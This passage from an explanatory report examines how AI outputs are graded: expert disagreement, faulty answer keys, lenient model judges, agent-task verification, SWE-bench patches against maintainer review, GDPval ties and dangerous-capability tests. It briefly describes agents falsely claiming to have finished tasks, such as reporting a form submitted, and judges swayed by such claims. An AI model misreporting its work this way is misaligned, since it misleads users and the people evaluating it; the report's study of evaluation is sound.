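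Even specialists often disagree about partial progress. In *IMProofBench* (2025), several experts graded answers to 18 research-level questions on a scale from 0 to 3. In 144 pairwise comparisons, they gave the same grade 56.2% of the time and were within one point of each other 89.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. They agreed on whether the end result was correct 93.7% of the time. In some disagreements, the second grader marked a correct answer wrong because they didn't know that a theorem cited by the model existed and applied.

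A test of model judges can hide this difficulty by leaving out disputed proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds such a test from the First Proof grades. It drops one system and every proof on which the referees disagreed, leaving 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones. The editors had graded 16 proofs by the three remaining systems as flawless or needing only minor revisions, so the test omits most of the near misses.

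Model judges are most likely to be too generous when they give partial credit. *RefGrader* (2025) found that a model grading competition proofs from 0 to 7 tended to give weak and partly correct proofs too many points. The same model would have looked accurate if it only had to separate correct proofs from incorrect ones. Raising a proof from 1 point to 3 inflates an average score but doesn't change a strict one.

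First Proof changed its scoring rule for its third round, in October 2026. Scores now run from −1 to 1, and a proof counts as correct at 0.5 or above. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the new scale accounts for the burden of reading an incorrect proof. A system can avoid a negative score by declining to answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that one system declined five problems and got zero for each. ProofCouncil had the round's best result, with nine correct proofs. That count still includes proofs with minor errors, and the problems were new, so the rise from six to nine doesn't measure the system's progress.

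### When the reference solution is wrong

A strict grader can only be as accurate as its answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists and asked for numerical results, so that a model judge wouldn't have to decide whether two formulas were equivalent. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have made mistakes on several problems. When the experts rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and the corrected solutions matched Astra's answers. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

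This correction left the standard unchanged, so it isn't leniency. Suppose the key lists 4 but the correct answer is 2. Correcting the key gives credit to a model that answered 2 and takes it away from one that answered 4. A lenient grader who accepts anything close to 4 might credit both. In the formula for lenient grading, correcting the key raises s, the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, while leniency raises f, the false credit rate.

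Chandra and colleagues also widened the answer key for two questions that hadn't fully specified their conventions. The wider key covers only the conventions seen in their runs, so it may be unfair to later systems that use others.

Ansari and colleagues found many more faults when physicists reviewed questions from six benchmarks. They attributed 308 apparent model errors as follows:

| Cause | Cases |
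|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference solution | 194 |
| Correct answer that the grader rejected | 95 |
| Genuine model error | 19 |

In one case, a program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same value. In another, the question didn't say which of two conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

The physicists gave no credit for near misses. On one question, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found three factors, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves. It made the same mistake in all four attempts, so it got no credit under pass@4 either, though it probably would have got some under a partial-credit rule.

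### Reviewing only the rejected answers

As with the review of apparent mistakes on ImageNet, re-grading only the rejected answers can't lower a score, however careful the reviewers are. Suppose a grader accepts 60 of 100 answers and rejects 40, with five mistakes in each group. The mistakes cancel out, so the score of 60% is right. If experts review only the rejected answers, the score rises to 65%. If they review all 100, it stays at 60%.

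In *TheoPhysEval*, the known corrections came from answers that had seemed wrong. Accepted answers could also be wrong, but the risk is probably small because a wrong calculation would rarely produce the same unguessable number as the key. However, some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so a model and a reference solution could share a mistake.

The risk is greater in the physics review. On four of the six benchmarks, the experts reviewed only questions where the grader had rejected every GPT-5.6-Sol attempt in an earlier run. For the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, they reviewed 98 of 202 questions and removed 86 as faulty. GPT-5.6-Sol's average rose from 47.3% to 78.7% when only the remaining 116 were counted.

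Removing the questions could explain that entire rise. If the model had earned nothing on the 86, it would score 82.3% on the rest under the original verdicts. Removing questions with wrong or ambiguous answers is reasonable, but the other 104 had no such review, and some may also have faulty answer keys that the model happened to match.

The choice of questions may also have favoured GPT-5.6-Sol over other models. A faulty question on which it received no credit was removed, while one that lowered only the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stayed in. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Fable grew from a quarter of a point to three points, which is consistent with such a bias, although Fable may be weaker on the remaining questions.

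The reviews of the other two benchmarks are better evidence that the original scores were too low, because the experts didn't choose which questions to review based on the model's answers. On CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, they reviewed all 50 questions, repaired 29 and removed one. GPT-5.6-Sol's average rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same grading procedure. Some repairs added assumptions that the original questions left out, so the new score measures how well the model solves a problem when it doesn't have to guess what the author meant.

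The independent tester Artificial Analysis had reported that GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32.3% on 70 challenges from CritPt, a set of research-level challenges. The physicists reviewed the 56 they had the expertise to assess, and derived their own reference solutions because the official ones weren't available. Before they repaired any questions, the model scored 82.6% on those 56. Even if it had failed all 14 others, it would have scored 66% overall, about twice the reported figure.

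## Agent work: finished tasks, patches and deliverables

Evaluators increasingly give AI systems whole jobs instead of questions. An agent (a system that acts through software as well as writing text) might have to change a booking, repair a program or prepare a budget. Almost finishing such a job can be worth very little. If an agent fills in all 19 fields of a visa application but never presses the submit button, the office receives nothing, though a rubric with one point per step would give the run 95%. If the agent also reports that it submitted the application, the applicant may be worse off than without its help. But an applicant who checks the form before sending it has still been saved most of the work.

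### Did the agent finish?

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that tests how well model judges notice unfinished work. Agents from four model families carried out tasks on websites, Android phones, and Windows and Ubuntu computers. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. Of the final 1,019 runs, 440 had succeeded and 579 had failed. Under the benchmark's strict standard, even a correct answer counted as a failure if the agent hadn't found or checked it in its environment, much as TREC's strict score excluded correct answers without support.

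Each of 27 judges then read the instruction, the text of the agent's thoughts and actions, and the last five screenshots. Sun and colleagues report success recall, the share of successful runs that the judge accepts, and fail recall, the share of failed runs that it rejects. The false credit rate is 1 minus fail recall. The last column below is calculated from the two recall figures and the true success rate of 43%.

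| Judge | Success recall | Fail recall | Success rate the judge would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 99.1% | 54.9% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 36% |

Most judges were lenient, and together they accepted about three failed runs for every successful one they rejected. GPT-5.2 was the clearest exception. Qwen3-VL-235B accepted 45% of the failed runs, but it credited only about 9% of wrong answers when Ren and colleagues used it to grade short answers. A judge's record on short answers is therefore a poor guide to how it will grade agents.

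Every judge did worse on 284 runs chosen for their difficulty, mostly ones the human annotators had disagreed about. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 69.7% of them correctly. A judge that rejected every run would have done as well, because 198 of them had failed. Qwen3-VL-235B caught about five of those failures. Because the runs were chosen to be hard, these figures don't describe a typical run.

In two thirds of their errors, the judges accepted an incomplete task. In one of the study's examples, the task required a particular command that never appears in the record, but the agent's own account outweighed that evidence. To find out what judges rely on, Sun and colleagues changed or removed parts of the record. Choosing different screenshots changed average accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions lowered it by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts.

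The researchers conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screen, so a confident claim of success misleads them. The experiment supports only part of this. When the researchers removed the agent's thoughts but kept its actions, accuracy fell by just 1.8 points. Much of what judges use from the text is therefore the record of the agent's actions, which is legitimate evidence. Removing only the closing claim would test the conclusion more directly.

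Long tasks make the problem worse because the last few screenshots can't confirm everything that should have happened earlier. On another benchmark, OSWorld, the judges' false credit rate rose from 20% to 37% when runs went past 16 steps. An agent that takes many steps could get more false credit than a quicker one with the same true success rate, and such uneven leniency can reverse a ranking.

Combining judges hardly helps, since they tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of the best three gained about one point. At least one judge was right on 99% of the runs, but as with pass@k, that helps only if you can tell which one. Training had a larger effect. After Sun and colleagues trained a small model, OS-Shepherd-9B, partly on failed runs that looked like successes, its fail recall rose from 59.9% to 86.0%, while its success recall fell from 98.9% to 86.6%.

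### Patches that pass the tests

Programming tasks seem to avoid these problems, because a program can test whether the code works. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. As Epoch AI explains, a model gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests, one for the fix and one for functions that already worked and must keep working.

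METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares SWE-bench's tests with the judgment of maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project's code. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 problems. Counts in the appendix suggest that 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models, and didn't tell them who had written each patch.

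The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this as a measure of the maintainers' own inconsistency and adjusts for it by dividing their acceptance rate for the models' patches by 0.68. The models passed the tests in about 56% of their attempts, and the maintainers would have merged about 21%, which the adjustment raises to 31%. By METR's unrounded figures, the adjustment narrows the gap between the two rates from 34.9 to 24.2 percentage points. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

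The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as they rejected the human ones, and that they never merge a bad one. It also relies on a sample of only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 18 and 30 points. METR's confidence intervals leave out this uncertainty, but there is still a clear gap even at the low end of that range.

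Some of the rejected patches were near misses. METR also asked the maintainers to rate how far each patch had progressed towards one they could merge. Counting every test-passing patch rated above 80% as a success reduces the unadjusted gap from 34.9 points to 23.8, so the tests were more lenient than even a generous human standard. Maintainers rejected patches for reasons ranging from poor style to breaking other code or not solving the problem at all, and a programmer could fix some of these much faster than others.

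Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so those tests may reject a different solution that works. METR found little of this in a small, non-random sample. Maintainers reviewed the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem.

Changing the grader also affected the ranking. METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs to do tasks at which the model should succeed half the time.

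| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 drops from second place to a tie for last, and three of the ten pairs of models swap order. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'. The exact horizons are uncertain because the tasks vary little in length and METR had to extrapolate. METR considers only the large difference in level to be robust.

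Leniency may also have exaggerated the models' progress, but this is less certain. By the adjusted scores, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5). The difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) among models that were the best at their release. On one of the three projects, the maintainers' rate rose faster than the test score.

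METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better. But the test scores overstated the share of problems the models could solve without further work. METR suggests that this makes one of its earlier findings slightly less surprising. In early 2025 it had reported that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down, although the best models could already pass the tests on 40% to 52% of the problems.

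### Winning, tying and being good enough

A sales presentation has no tests to pass, so evaluators often compare it with a professional's. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark with tasks from 44 occupations. An expert in the occupation compares the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives scores with and without the ties. The last two rows are calculated from the first two.

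| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Clear wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| Ties | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Losses | 61.2% | 29.1% | 25.9% |

The three models rank in the same order whether or not ties count, but the gaps between them change a great deal. GPT-5.2 Thinking leads GPT-5 by 32 points if ties count and by 14 if they don't. GPT-5.2 Pro's lead over Thinking grows from 3 points to 10 when ties are excluded. The sharp rise in ties since GPT-5 may mean that the models' work had become harder to tell from a professional's, or that graders had begun to call ties more freely.

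OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2 Thinking performs at or above expert level on these tasks doesn't depend on the ties, since the model won more comparisons than it lost. Whether ties count could still matter when two models have close scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 Pro 82.3%. Counting only clear wins might reverse that order, because GPT-5.2 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 Thinking was seven points larger without ties.

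The graders often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues score a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and define the agreement between two graders as

$$1-|H_1-H_2|$$

where H₁ and H₂ are their scores for the same piece of work. A win against a tie therefore counts as half agreement. Agreement between human experts averaged 70.8%, and agreement between experts and OpenAI's model grader averaged 65.7%. Two graders who chose wins, ties and losses at random in GPT-5's proportions would reach about 53%. The model grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed less well with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

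Work that loses to a professional's can still be usable. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 29% of its deliverables bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic. They found about 48% acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and they preferred GPT-5's version in the other 23%.

If these shares hold for all of GPT-5's losses, about 18% of its work was unfit for use. Its score could then be 36% if only wins count, 39% if ties also count, or about 82% if all usable work counts. The 82% figure is probably too high, because the experts didn't reconsider the wins, and a deliverable can beat a professional's and still be unusable.

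The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real paid freelance projects. Work passes if it is at least as good as a professional's. Ties therefore pass, as they do under GDPval's more lenient count, but the scores are much lower. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a later model than GPT-5.5. The projects themselves probably explain most of the difference from GDPval. GDPval's instructions give each task's full context, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened them.

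When the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects, two graders who each accepted 2.5% at random would have agreed on 95% of them. High raw agreement from that time would therefore be weak evidence that graders can judge today's much better work consistently.

### Readiness for work and tests for danger

A company that wants to let an agent work unsupervised has to know how often the finished job is right. A lenient score overstates this, and no one reviews the work to catch the near misses. With supervision, a near miss takes up the reviewer's time instead. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a professional needs an average of 404 minutes to do a GDPval task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If the reviewer accepts 39% of GPT-5's attempts and does the rest from scratch, the average time is 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 355 minutes. Including the few minutes the model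 needs, the work goes 1.12 times as fast as it would without the model.

Skipping the review would make the work about 90 times as fast, but the client would also receive the failures. Asking the model to try again until the work is acceptable raises GPT-5's speedup only to 1.39 times. For GPT-4o, which succeeded on 12.5% of the tasks, retrying more than doubles the time needed because every attempt takes another review, and pass@k doesn't count that review time.

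By the same arithmetic, work with GPT-5.2 Thinking would go about 1.8 times as fast if the reviewer accepted ties, but 1.3 times as fast if the reviewer accepted only clear wins. Neither estimate accounts for catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses.

Someone testing whether a model could carry out a cyberattack has more reason to grade leniently, because underestimating the ability could leave a dangerous model without safeguards, while overestimating it leads to unnecessary restrictions. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5's cybersecurity abilities as "High" in its framework for dangerous capabilities, one level below "Critical", and has added stricter filters that it expects some users to find annoying at first. That annoyance is a small harm compared with a successful attack on a hospital.

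Counting several attempts also makes more sense here, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked and try again if it didn't. An agent that succeeds on 5% of its attempts would be useless as an unsupervised employee, but in 20 independent attempts it would probably break in at least once. Partial progress matters too, because a skilled attacker may be able to finish a break-in that the agent couldn't.

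A strict standard taken from ordinary work can be the wrong way to measure dangerous skills. METR's maintainers rejected some patches for their style, but an attacker only needs code that runs, so the automated tests would be a better guide to that risk. METR also thinks better prompting could remove many of the problems the maintainers found, so a low merge rate would be poor evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

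The case for lenient grading doesn't justify crediting an agent's unverified claim that it broke into a system, because the evaluator learns little from such claims about what the agent can do. A test that flags every model also can't show when a dangerous ability first appeared. Leniency is cautious only if a pass leads to more safeguards. If the test measures whether a filter stopped the attack, a lenient grader gives the filter credit for attacks that got through.
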